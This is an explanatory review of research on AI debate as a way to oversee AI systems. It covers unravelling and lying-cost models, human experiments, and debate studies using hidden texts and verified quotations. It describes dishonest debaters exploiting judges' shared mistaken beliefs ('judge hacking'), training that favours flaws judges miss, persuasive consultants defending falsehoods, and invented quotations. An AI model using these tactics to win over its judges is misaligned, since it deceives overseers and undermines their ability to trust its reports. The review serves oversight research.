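The results are very different if speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a product from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 shows it. A buyer who sees no certificate can then infer that the grade is 4 or lower, so a seller with a 4 is better off showing it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade in turn, so the buyer learns the product's grade whatever it is. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen with only one speaker, but the buyer must know that the certificate exists and which way the seller would like to mislead.

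Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask what competition adds when information is verifiable. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows the parties' preferences and what information is relevant, competition may be unnecessary. Otherwise, competition generally isn't enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, even a naive decision-maker can end up fully informed, because each side wants to show any document the other would rather hide.

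This result, which writers on the adversarial legal system often cite, concerns documents that nobody can forge. It supports AI debates with verified quotations, because the debaters' interests are completely opposed, but it doesn't apply to the unseen coin, where there is no document.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, look for ways to draw conclusions that work even if the decision-maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little needs to be provable if the decision-maker knows that the speakers want different outcomes.

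Suppose, for example, that a burglary has 100 suspects, that each of the 99 innocent ones has a genuine alibi record, and that both debaters know who did it. Alice names a suspect. If she names an innocent one, Bob shows that person's alibi record and wins, so she does best to name the burglar. The judge can therefore accept any name that Bob fails to refute. Nobody has to prove the burglar guilty, and each debate requires at most one alibi record, whereas a judge working alone might have to check all 99.

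*Partial Provability in Communication Games*, an earlier working paper by Lipman and Seppi, assumes that speakers care about the decision and not about the information itself. Developers reward debaters in the same way. The paper's examples include political debates and trials. It also assumes that for each false claim someone holds a proof against it, which carries over less easily to AI debate. In the burglary example, this requires that the records still exist. If they have been destroyed, Bob can only say that the named suspect is innocent, and he would say the same if the suspect were the burglar.

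### When lying has a price

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes the case between free lies and impossible ones. As in the cheap-talk model, one sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to believe it is higher than it is. Here, however, each message has a literal meaning, such as "my number is 0.4", and the sender incurs a penalty for a false message. The penalty grows at an increasing rate as the message gets further from the truth, and a multiplier k scales it.

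In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so the exaggeration deceives nobody on average. But the receiver would also discount a truthful claim, so a sender who told the truth would seem to have a lower number than the true one. Senders with low numbers exaggerate by different amounts, so the receiver can work out their numbers exactly. Nobody can claim more than 1, so senders with high numbers end up making the same claims as each other. The messages approach the truth as k grows very large, but as k shrinks towards zero, claims become extremely inflated and the receiver can't tell a large share of senders apart.

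A judge can correct for exaggeration in a number, for instance by reading "0.6" as 0.5, but can't do this with a claim that a coin landed heads, because that claim has no degrees. Forcing debaters to commit to quantities might therefore reveal more than forcing them to choose a side, provided that false quantities carry a penalty.

Kartik names three sources of lying costs. The first is the risk that an audit later uncovers the lie and brings a penalty, which deters nobody if the fact can never be observed. The second is the effort of falsifying something, such as a company's books. This can apply to an unobservable fact if a debater has to produce records or a detailed account. The third is an aversion to lying, which experimenters have found in people even when their messages were formally cheap talk. Only this aversion could make somebody tell the truth about the coin when each debater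 says only one word.

### Competing experts and maths problems

*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested how people behave in a game similar to the one with the coin. In the experiment, 324 students answered two-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They had 60 seconds for each problem, and they earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone.

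In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. These two "experts" each announced "a" or "b" to the rest, typically 11 people. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly, and the other had the opposite incentive. The listeners knew that the experts had opposing incentives but not which expert gained from correct answers. Because the experts changed with each problem, nobody could build a reputation.

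The coin proof applies to this setup if we label each expert by the answer they want the listeners to choose. The expert who wants "a" is on the listeners' side when "a" is correct and against them when "b" is correct, but the contest between the experts is otherwise identical. Listeners who knew nothing about the maths should therefore gain nothing from the experts, and Boudreau and McCubbins predicted the same from cheap-talk theory.

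In some variations, experts paid a fine for each lie. In others, the experimenters checked the statements, always or half the time, and replaced false ones with the correct answer. In another, the experts exchanged reasons for their answers, with up to three turns each, and the listeners read the transcript. The table gives the main estimates, with earnings in cents per problem.

| Condition | Change in experts' truth-telling, compared with competition alone | Change in listeners' earnings, compared with working alone |
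|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +6 (not significant) |
| $1 fine per lie | +41 points | +23 |
| $15 fine per lie | +44 points | +29 |
| Checks half the time | +5 points (not significant) | +1 (not significant) |
| Checks half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +19 |
| Checks every time | +22 points (not significant) | +24 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 points (not significant) | +13 |

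Competition alone did little for the listeners' earnings, roughly in line with the theory. It raised the share of problems they got right, but that measure counts a blank as wrong, so it would also rise if listeners guessed more often. According to the paper's more favourable abstract, competition led experts to tell the truth often enough to improve people's decisions. This was mainly true when both experts gave the correct answer, in which case listeners earned about 25 cents more per problem than in other rounds with competing experts. When the experts disagreed, listeners earned about as much as people working alone.

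Listeners seem to have assumed that two matching statements were true. In theory this is a mistake, because if listeners trusted agreement, an expert paid for wrong answers would never agree with a truthful opponent. In practice, both experts lied together only twice, and some experts paid for wrong answers told the truth anyway, so listeners did better than the theory predicts.

The results on fines support the same conclusion. The hostile expert would gain $5.50 if 11 listeners answered wrongly and lose $5.50 if they all answered correctly, a difference of $11. A fine of only $1 still worked about as well as one of $15. Kartik likewise notes that experiments often find more communication than cheap-talk theory allows.

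Some of this apparent honesty may be inattention. Students who behaved oddly told the experimenters that they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. Boudreau and McCubbins also cite an earlier experiment that paid people to predict heads for an unseen coin toss, whether or not the coin landed heads. Only 86 percent predicted heads.

The exchange of reasons is the condition most like an AI debate. In it, the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so listeners could never rely on the two agreeing. Listeners still earned more than people working alone. This need not contradict the coin proof, because these were maths problems, and a good reason could help a listener see the answer.

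Boudreau and McCubbins's (2009) further analysis of the same experiments, *Competition in the Courtroom*, supports this explanation. It separated easy problems, which most of the control group solved, from hard ones, which most did not. On easy problems, people earned 29 cents alone, 25 cents with competing experts and 45 cents when the experts also exchanged reasons. On hard problems, they earned 2, 13 and 12 cents respectively. Exchanging reasons improved on competition alone only when most listeners could follow the maths. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments on hard problems were too difficult to understand or turned into mutual accusations of lying.

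The estimates for hard problems are unstable, however. With checks half the time, people lost 9 cents per problem, but they earned 43 cents when a $1 fine was added. Each condition also used only some of the problems. The 11-cent gain from competition alone on hard problems is therefore suggestive at best. It may come from experts who agreed on the truth, though the analysis does not test this separately.

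When an AI debate assigns sides, the debaters cannot agree, because one must always argue for the wrong answer. The original version lets both give the same answer, so the judge could trust agreement, as the students did. That would work only if the systems, like some of the students, told the truth even when lying would have earned a higher reward.

Nobody appears to have repeated the maths experiment exactly. In a later experiment with a different design, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari compared one sender with two equally informed senders whose interests conflicted. Senders could misreport, but only at a cost. Adding the second sender did not improve the decisions and left the senders worse off.

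## When the judge decides the last claim from prior belief

The proofs treat whatever the judge answers at a leaf as correct. A real judge who cannot check the claim and has no reason to believe one debater over the other can only go by how plausible the claim already seemed. That gives the judge very little to go on for a coin toss, but people have firm expectations about most other events and will answer confidently about something they never saw.

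A judge's prior beliefs are often right, and a judge who rejects far-fetched claims will do well on most questions. But in a debate, the debaters choose which claims the judge has to decide.

### Two ways to argue about a fire

Suppose a barn burned down one night and nobody saw the fire start. The cause was damp hay, which can heat up inside a stack until it catches fire. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that somebody set the barn alight, and she can argue for this in two ways.

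Bob's opponent could say that a stranger carried a can of petrol across the yard while the family sat at the window. Bob would dispute this, which would make it the leaf claim. The judge can't check it but finds it unlikely. Suppose 95 percent of people would reject it.

Alice could instead argue by elimination. There was no storm, the barn had no wiring, and the hay did not ignite on its own, so somebody must have started the fire. The first two claims are true, so Bob has to dispute the third. Suppose only 20 percent of people know that hay can ignite on its own, and the rest believe Alice.

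Alice argues by elimination and wins four times out of five. Bob plays perfectly. He finds the false claim and brings the debate to it, but he loses because the judge's prior belief about hay is wrong.

A test of the judge's general reliability might not reveal the problem. If 14 of every 15 leaf claims that people ordinarily meet are like the stranger and one is like the hay, the judge's average accuracy is

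(14 × 95% + 1 × 20%) / 15 = 90%

If a judge is right 90 percent of the time and errs at random, enough runs can expose a liar. More runs don't help when the judge decides from prior belief, because Alice can bring every run back to the hay.

Asking more people helps when each is more likely to be right than wrong, but it makes things worse on a claim that most people get wrong. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 11 people is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. On the hay claim, one person chosen at random is right 20 percent of the time, but a majority of 11 is right only about 1 percent of the time.

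Courts show both errors that vary between judges and errors that judges share. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, reports that asylum judges differ enormously in their rulings even though they receive cases at random. Averaging over several judges would reduce the error from this variation. But the review also lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges share biases. They favour evidence for what they already believe, neglect how common something was beforehand, and find an outcome more predictable once they know it happened.

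Alice doesn't need to know why the hay argument works to use it, because training rewards whatever wins. Training can therefore steer debaters towards arguments whose flaws the judge is likely to miss, without anyone planning it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect when people review research by AI agents, where optimisation leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

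### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, gives two conditions for debate to be safe. A debate stands in for working through a large tree of arguments, so the first condition is that the verdict people would reach by working through the whole tree is safe, even with small disturbances. The second is that training produces debates that match that verdict. Irving notes that systematic human bias can break the first condition, whether or not training meets the second. His example is AI systems doing safety research, where the bias is that people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

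*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute, describes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The questions come from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each kind of question arises.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ as untrustworthy. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

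In the barn example, most people are wrong on one question in 15, or about 7 percent. If ε is 7 percent, Bob can mark the questions about hay and overrule the judge, so Alice's false argument fails. But if Alice truthfully says that the hay caught fire by itself, and her case rests on that one leaf, a dishonest Bob can overrule the judge there too. The rule makes it harder to win with a false claim, but it also lets a dishonest debater defeat true claims that rest on only a few leaves.

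Choosing μ is also difficult. It could describe the questions people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters bring them. These may be very different, because debaters could concentrate on strange questions that rarely arise elsewhere. People might then be wrong about most of the leaves they see, even if they are right about nearly all ordinary questions. Developers can watch the debaters to find out which questions they ask, but they still have to assume that people answer enough of those questions correctly.

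Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, who says whether he would reject each question. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps him from adapting to earlier ones, and testing him on sample questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

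A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with. This could help with a hard calculation, but a larger team still can't observe a past event, such as who was in a yard on a particular night. The other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This finds a value of ε at which debate is still useful, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

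The same reader raised an objection that applies especially to single past events. Suppose we replace the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. If Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, he can overrule every answer relevant to that program, because questions about it make up a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Questions about one barn fire make up just as small a fraction, so Bob could overrule every answer about the fire.

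### When a jury helps

Another remedy is to use several judges who make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues attribute this proposal to *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), where "judge hacking" means exploiting a judge's errors. Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk, but they don't expect larger juries to help when the jurors share a bias.

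In the barn example, suppose 90 percent of farmers know about damp hay. A jury of three farmers and eight other people would still usually get the answer wrong, while a jury of eight farmers and three others would usually get it right. But whoever chooses the jury has to know to ask farmers. Alice could also look for a claim that farmers get wrong. A jury therefore has to be reliable on every claim a debater could steer the debate towards, not just on average.

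The usual argument for counting votes assumes that, once the truth is fixed, one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. *When consensus acquits*, a study of unanimous verdicts, notes that this independence guarantees that more agreement is a stronger reason to convict. Without it, ten matching votes might reflect one shared mistake.

AI judges often fail this condition. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared juries that used the median of several models' scores with the most accurate single judge. No jury was significantly better than that judge on any test set. On one set, a jury was ahead by one pair of answers out of 354.

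*RoPoLL* (2026) proposes a way to combine an AI jury's scores that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jurors, whereas one corrupted juror can bias an ordinary average by any amount. On the hay claim, however, 80 percent of the jurors are sincerely mistaken, which is more than the method can tolerate.

If developers know which errors judges tend to make, they can try to correct for them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling evaluators' mistaken beliefs so that a system can still learn the right values from their feedback. The same approach might work for the barn fire. Nobody can observe how it began, but researchers can test whether damp hay can ignite, and developers could then give less weight to judges who think it impossible. This works for mistaken general beliefs but doesn't help with a particular fact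 that general knowledge can't settle.

### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate could correct people who already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, including one that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

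Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, then discussed the claim with AI systems for three rounds and answered again. Copies of GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judge could question them. The AI systems had reference sources and cited them, but the judges had no access to them. After quality checks, there were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
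|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are how much more accurate judges were with debate than with consultancy. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

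The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else. Their general attitude to COVID-19 evidently did not lead them to the wrong answer on most of these claims, so the experiment is a fairly mild test of systematic error. The judges' confidence in each answer is more informative. Debate corrected 61.5 percent of those who were wrong with a confidence of 40 or less out of 100, but only a third of those who were wrong with a confidence above 70.

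In consultancy, a fluent argument can easily sway a judge who cannot check it. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half switched to the wrong one. Debate gave judges an opposing argument, and mainstream judges abandoned correct answers in 8.6 percent of sessions, compared with 22.9 percent under consultancy.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change. Across the COVID-19 and climate claims, debate's lead over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 percent. The researchers also asked AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. On the COVID-19 claims, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after debate, compared with 69.8 percent for AI judges without a persona.

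### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know much about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each pair had one true statement and one false statement that fitted a broader misconception. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed would probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

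About half the participants held the false general belief. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nothing carried over between topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each and did not know what the judge believed. The study collected 507 human judgments.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after group discussion |
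|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

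The first row and the two voting rows show statistically significant gains. The single judges gave 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. They improved by 16 points partly because they started below chance. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. So the experiment is better evidence that debate weakened false beliefs than that it made these judges reliable.

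In the second row, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. Their answers suggest that they may have revised their broader belief, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

Voting gave the highest accuracy, but most of the improvement seems to come from the debate. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgments they had already collected in the debate and discussion conditions. After debate, individual judgments were right 61.3 percent of the time. A majority vote raised that by only about one point, and a weighted vote by about four. Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy.

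The judges' confidence somewhat predicted whether they were right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 27.6 percent of judgments reached that level. Developers could keep only these judgments, though a quarter of them would still be wrong.

### AI judges who hold on to a false belief

The results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, they usually had the right answer already. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

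Carro and colleagues then told some judges to adopt the true general belief and others the false one. The same debates pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with the false one. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro overcome the false belief more often, raising its accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

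These judges may have been following instructions more than weighing evidence. The researchers prompted them to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and acknowledge that these instructions may conflict.

Panels of identical models showed the shared-error problem. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not improve its accuracy. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Without that requirement, minority judges in panels of three gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7 percent of the time.

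Seven-judge panels of different models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. This supports using diverse juries, but the panels also mixed demographic personas, so the gain cannot be credited to the models alone.

### Evidence that existed outside the debate

Both studies used facts on the public record. Airlines did fly supersonic passengers, and scientists have measured what cloth masks block. The judges could not look anything up during the debate, but the debater on the true side could draw on real studies, dates and events. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources, and Claude Opus 4.5 had probably been trained on much of the relevant material. The debater on the false side had to explain that evidence away or invent an alternative.

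That difference between the two sides is one way debate can avoid the coin result. Judges may have noticed that one account was more detailed or coherent, even though they could not confirm any of it. In a debate about the barn fire, the debater arguing for the truth may have no such record to draw on. A gain of 7 or 16 points on public facts is therefore weak evidence that debate would help as much when nobody has recorded the answer.

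The judges' prior knowledge may also have helped. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that they probably did so partly because the human evaluators knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

In both studies, the researchers assigned the claims and did not train the debaters to beat these judges, so the debaters could not do what Alice did with the hay. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance on fixed claims. A debater trained to win could look for claims on which most judges are confidently wrong, and in the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected confidently wrong judges least often.

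## Experiments with hidden texts and verified quotations

Judges in the COVID-19 and technology debates had to rely on the debaters' accounts of what the evidence showed. In an older line of experiments, only the debaters can read the text containing the evidence, but they can show the judge verified quotations from it.

The texts usually come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four answer options, and the experimenters keep the right one and a wrong one that readers found tempting. Most of the studies favour questions that people got wrong after skimming the passage for 45 seconds but right when they could read it without a time limit.

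### What the quotation tool checks

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to check debaters' quotations. A debater puts a passage between quotation tags, and the program searches the story for the same words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It marks the passage as verified if it finds them and as unverified if it doesn't. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified passages.

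If the debaters disagree about whether a sentence appears in the story, the tool settles that leaf claim correctly every time. The judge therefore has the kind of oracle that the correctness proofs require, but only for claims about which words the text contains. These experiments test debate with hidden evidence and partial verification, which is easier for the judge than having nothing to check.

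An example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a judge can know a quotation is genuine and still have to decide which side has read it correctly. The question is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says that its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer for the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

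A quotation also cannot prove that something is absent from the story. The honest side says that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and no single passage can show this. But the opponent has read the whole story and would gain by quoting a passage that mentions them. If the opponent doesn't quote one, the judge has some evidence that the claim is true, as with the missing photograph of the coin.

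### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The earliest of these experiments hid the text only partly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Writers could use up to 500 characters per argument and attached one to three passages from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

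The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the whole story or click on a passage to see its place in the text. They alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the selected passages, and the story with both passages and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the passages but no arguments. Judges who said in a follow-up survey that they had read the passages were significantly more accurate than those who had not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter of the judges said they distrusted them.

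The writers in that study had not responded to each other, so the two-turn study added rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better-performing half of a larger group, had up to five minutes per judgment and always saw the selected passages. They were right 74.8 percent of the time without arguments, 72.8 percent with opening arguments, and 72.2 percent with both opening arguments and rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

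Parrish and colleagues also tried a scoring rule under which judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure. Judges abstained on roughly a fifth to a quarter of questions. They gave wrong answers 13.7 percent of the time without arguments and 13.3 percent with them. These judges could consult the story and already had the key passages, so the arguments could add less than they would for a judge who saw nothing else.

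### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and recruited stronger debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each turn allowed 750 characters, up to 250 of which could be verified quotations. After every round the judge commented, stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

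where p is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe and stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much. A judge who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Characters of new quotation per round (limit 500) | Judge's average score |
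|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | −1.16 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by ten points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). It was also the only format in which the average judge scored better than they would have by stopping immediately at 50 percent. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy four months after the debates began and the debaters changed over that time.

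Human debates also needed less evidence, revealing 3.5 percent of the story on average, compared with 5.8 percent in human consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so a debater need not prove everything. This explanation depends on the quotation tool, because a judge can infer more from an opponent's silence when that opponent could have quoted a passage disproving the claim.

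The AI debater, GPT-4, quoted about a third as much new material as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4's poor use of evidence may be one reason, but the model was also bad at defending falsehoods: judges were right 87 percent of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60 percent when a human consultant did.

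### Better AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters the following year. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, a debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300.

| Judge | No debate | Consultancy | Debate | Judge who can read the story |
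|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The main human test used 21 judges and 47 questions. The no-debate figure for people comes from a separate test with 24 questions, so that comparison is approximate. On these figures, one consultant with verified quotations raised people's accuracy by 18 points, and debate raised it by another 10. The AI judge gained 6 points from consultancy and a further 22 from debate. Letting people question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

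Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters to test what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They rated the debaters by how often they won, using Elo, a rating system from chess. Debaters with higher ratings gained more from arguing for the true answer, and judges were more accurate when both debaters were strong. In consultancy, by contrast, making consultants more persuasive helped them most when they defended wrong answers.

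This result is encouraging for debate, but the stronger debaters also used longer passages and more verified ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Debaters were therefore persuasive partly because they used quotations the tool could verify. If nothing had marked invented quotations as unverified, selecting for persuasiveness might have favoured them.

With six judges, weighting votes by confidence raised people's accuracy in debate from 88 percent to as much as 98 percent, a much larger gain than voting produced in the study of unfamiliar technologies. Each judge had read a different debate on the same question, so the vote could correct for one debater's poor choice of quotations or one judge's mistake. Khan and colleagues could not tell which correction contributed more to the gain. Both kinds of error vary from one debate to the next, so voting can reduce them, but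 it is less able to correct a false belief that most people share, such as the one about damp hay.

### Beyond science fiction

Kenton and colleagues tested hidden texts with three sets of questions: QuALITY, questions about Wikipedia articles, and difficult science questions for which the debaters had an expert's explanation of the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four AI models acted as judges.

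Three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on their own. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than on its own. All four did best when they could read the text. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy here too, but by less than Khan and colleagues found.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. In a single round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can rebut the other or narrow the dispute. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. The step-by-step narrowing central to the theory seems to have contributed little to these results.

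### Taking the quotations away

Khan and colleagues tested the quotation tool most directly, using GPT-4-Turbo in every role. They compared debaters who could only quote, only argue, or do both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

A dishonest debater who can only quote has to find real sentences that mislead, but one who can also argue can explain away sentences that contradict its answer. People in the single-turn study also did best when they saw the selected passages without arguments. Kenton and colleagues infer from the GPT-4-Turbo test that verifying quotations improved accuracy more than argument did. They also doubt that people supervising a much stronger AI system would have a tool for verifying quotations.

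In another test, Khan and colleagues altered finished debates on 150 questions. They removed the quotation tags or relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. Under an early set of instructions, the AI judge was about equally accurate whatever they changed, because it believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to emphasise the labels, accuracy was high when the dishonest side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the honest side's were, even though the quoted words had not changed.

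Human judges also relied heavily on quotations, and 81 percent of the 16 who answered a survey said that quotations mostly determined their decisions. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can present verified evidence. Without it, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different version of the story, and the judge could not find out. The researchers expect useful debates to rely on evidence such as trusted sources and experimental data.

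### Missing evidence and faulty reasoning

Two of the teams read the sessions that human judges got wrong and labelled the causes. Michael and colleagues had about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and Khan and colleagues had 161 in total. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts with each label, and a verdict could have more than one label.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues, debate | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy |
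|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Answer was hard to show with quotations | – | – | 26% | 5% |
| Answer was only implicit in the text | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |

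In consultancy, most mistakes came from evidence the judge never saw. A dishonest consultant could quote selectively, and a judge who asked for contrary passages could not tell whether the consultant was hiding them or none existed. An opponent largely solves this by supplying the missing passages.

Missing evidence was also a common cause of mistakes in debates, but in those cases the honest side had access to the right passage and failed to use it. More skilled debaters should do this less often. Skill would help less when no passage settles the question. The closest cases in these experiments are questions whose answers were implicit or hard to show with quotations. These were probably rare by design, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

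Faulty reasoning matters more once the judge has all the evidence. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 wrong verdicts from tasks without a hidden text. Half came from logic puzzles that stated every premise, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of those 12. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge did not act on it. The other 12 came from questions about common misconceptions. Six of those involved an ambiguous question, and only one required verified outside information.

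### The dispute over consultancy

Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, which a system trained to be helpful would not normally do.

Michael and colleagues argue that the even split keeps the comparison fair, because a debate also gives the judge two answers that are equally likely to be right. They also want consultancy to stand in for a future system that has learned to tell people convincing falsehoods, and a consultant who always tried to help would not test that. They concede that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time.

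To study what happens when the stronger AI defends the answer it would have chosen itself, Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts in which it had been assigned that answer. On hidden texts the model chose correctly 88 percent of the time, and judges reached more accurate verdicts with consultancy than with debate. But when the model chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing the error in debate, where an opponent argued against it.

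Consultancy can still be more accurate overall because a judge who accepts everything the model proposes is right 88 percent of the time. There are about seven correct answers for every wrong one, so if adding an opponent makes judges reject a few more of the correct answers, each percentage point of accuracy lost on those cancels out about seven points gained on the wrong ones. Debate is then worthwhile only if the model is wrong more often or if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Kenton and colleagues think that noticing the stronger model's mistakes may matter most in training, because the model is rewarded for a mistake that the judge accepts.

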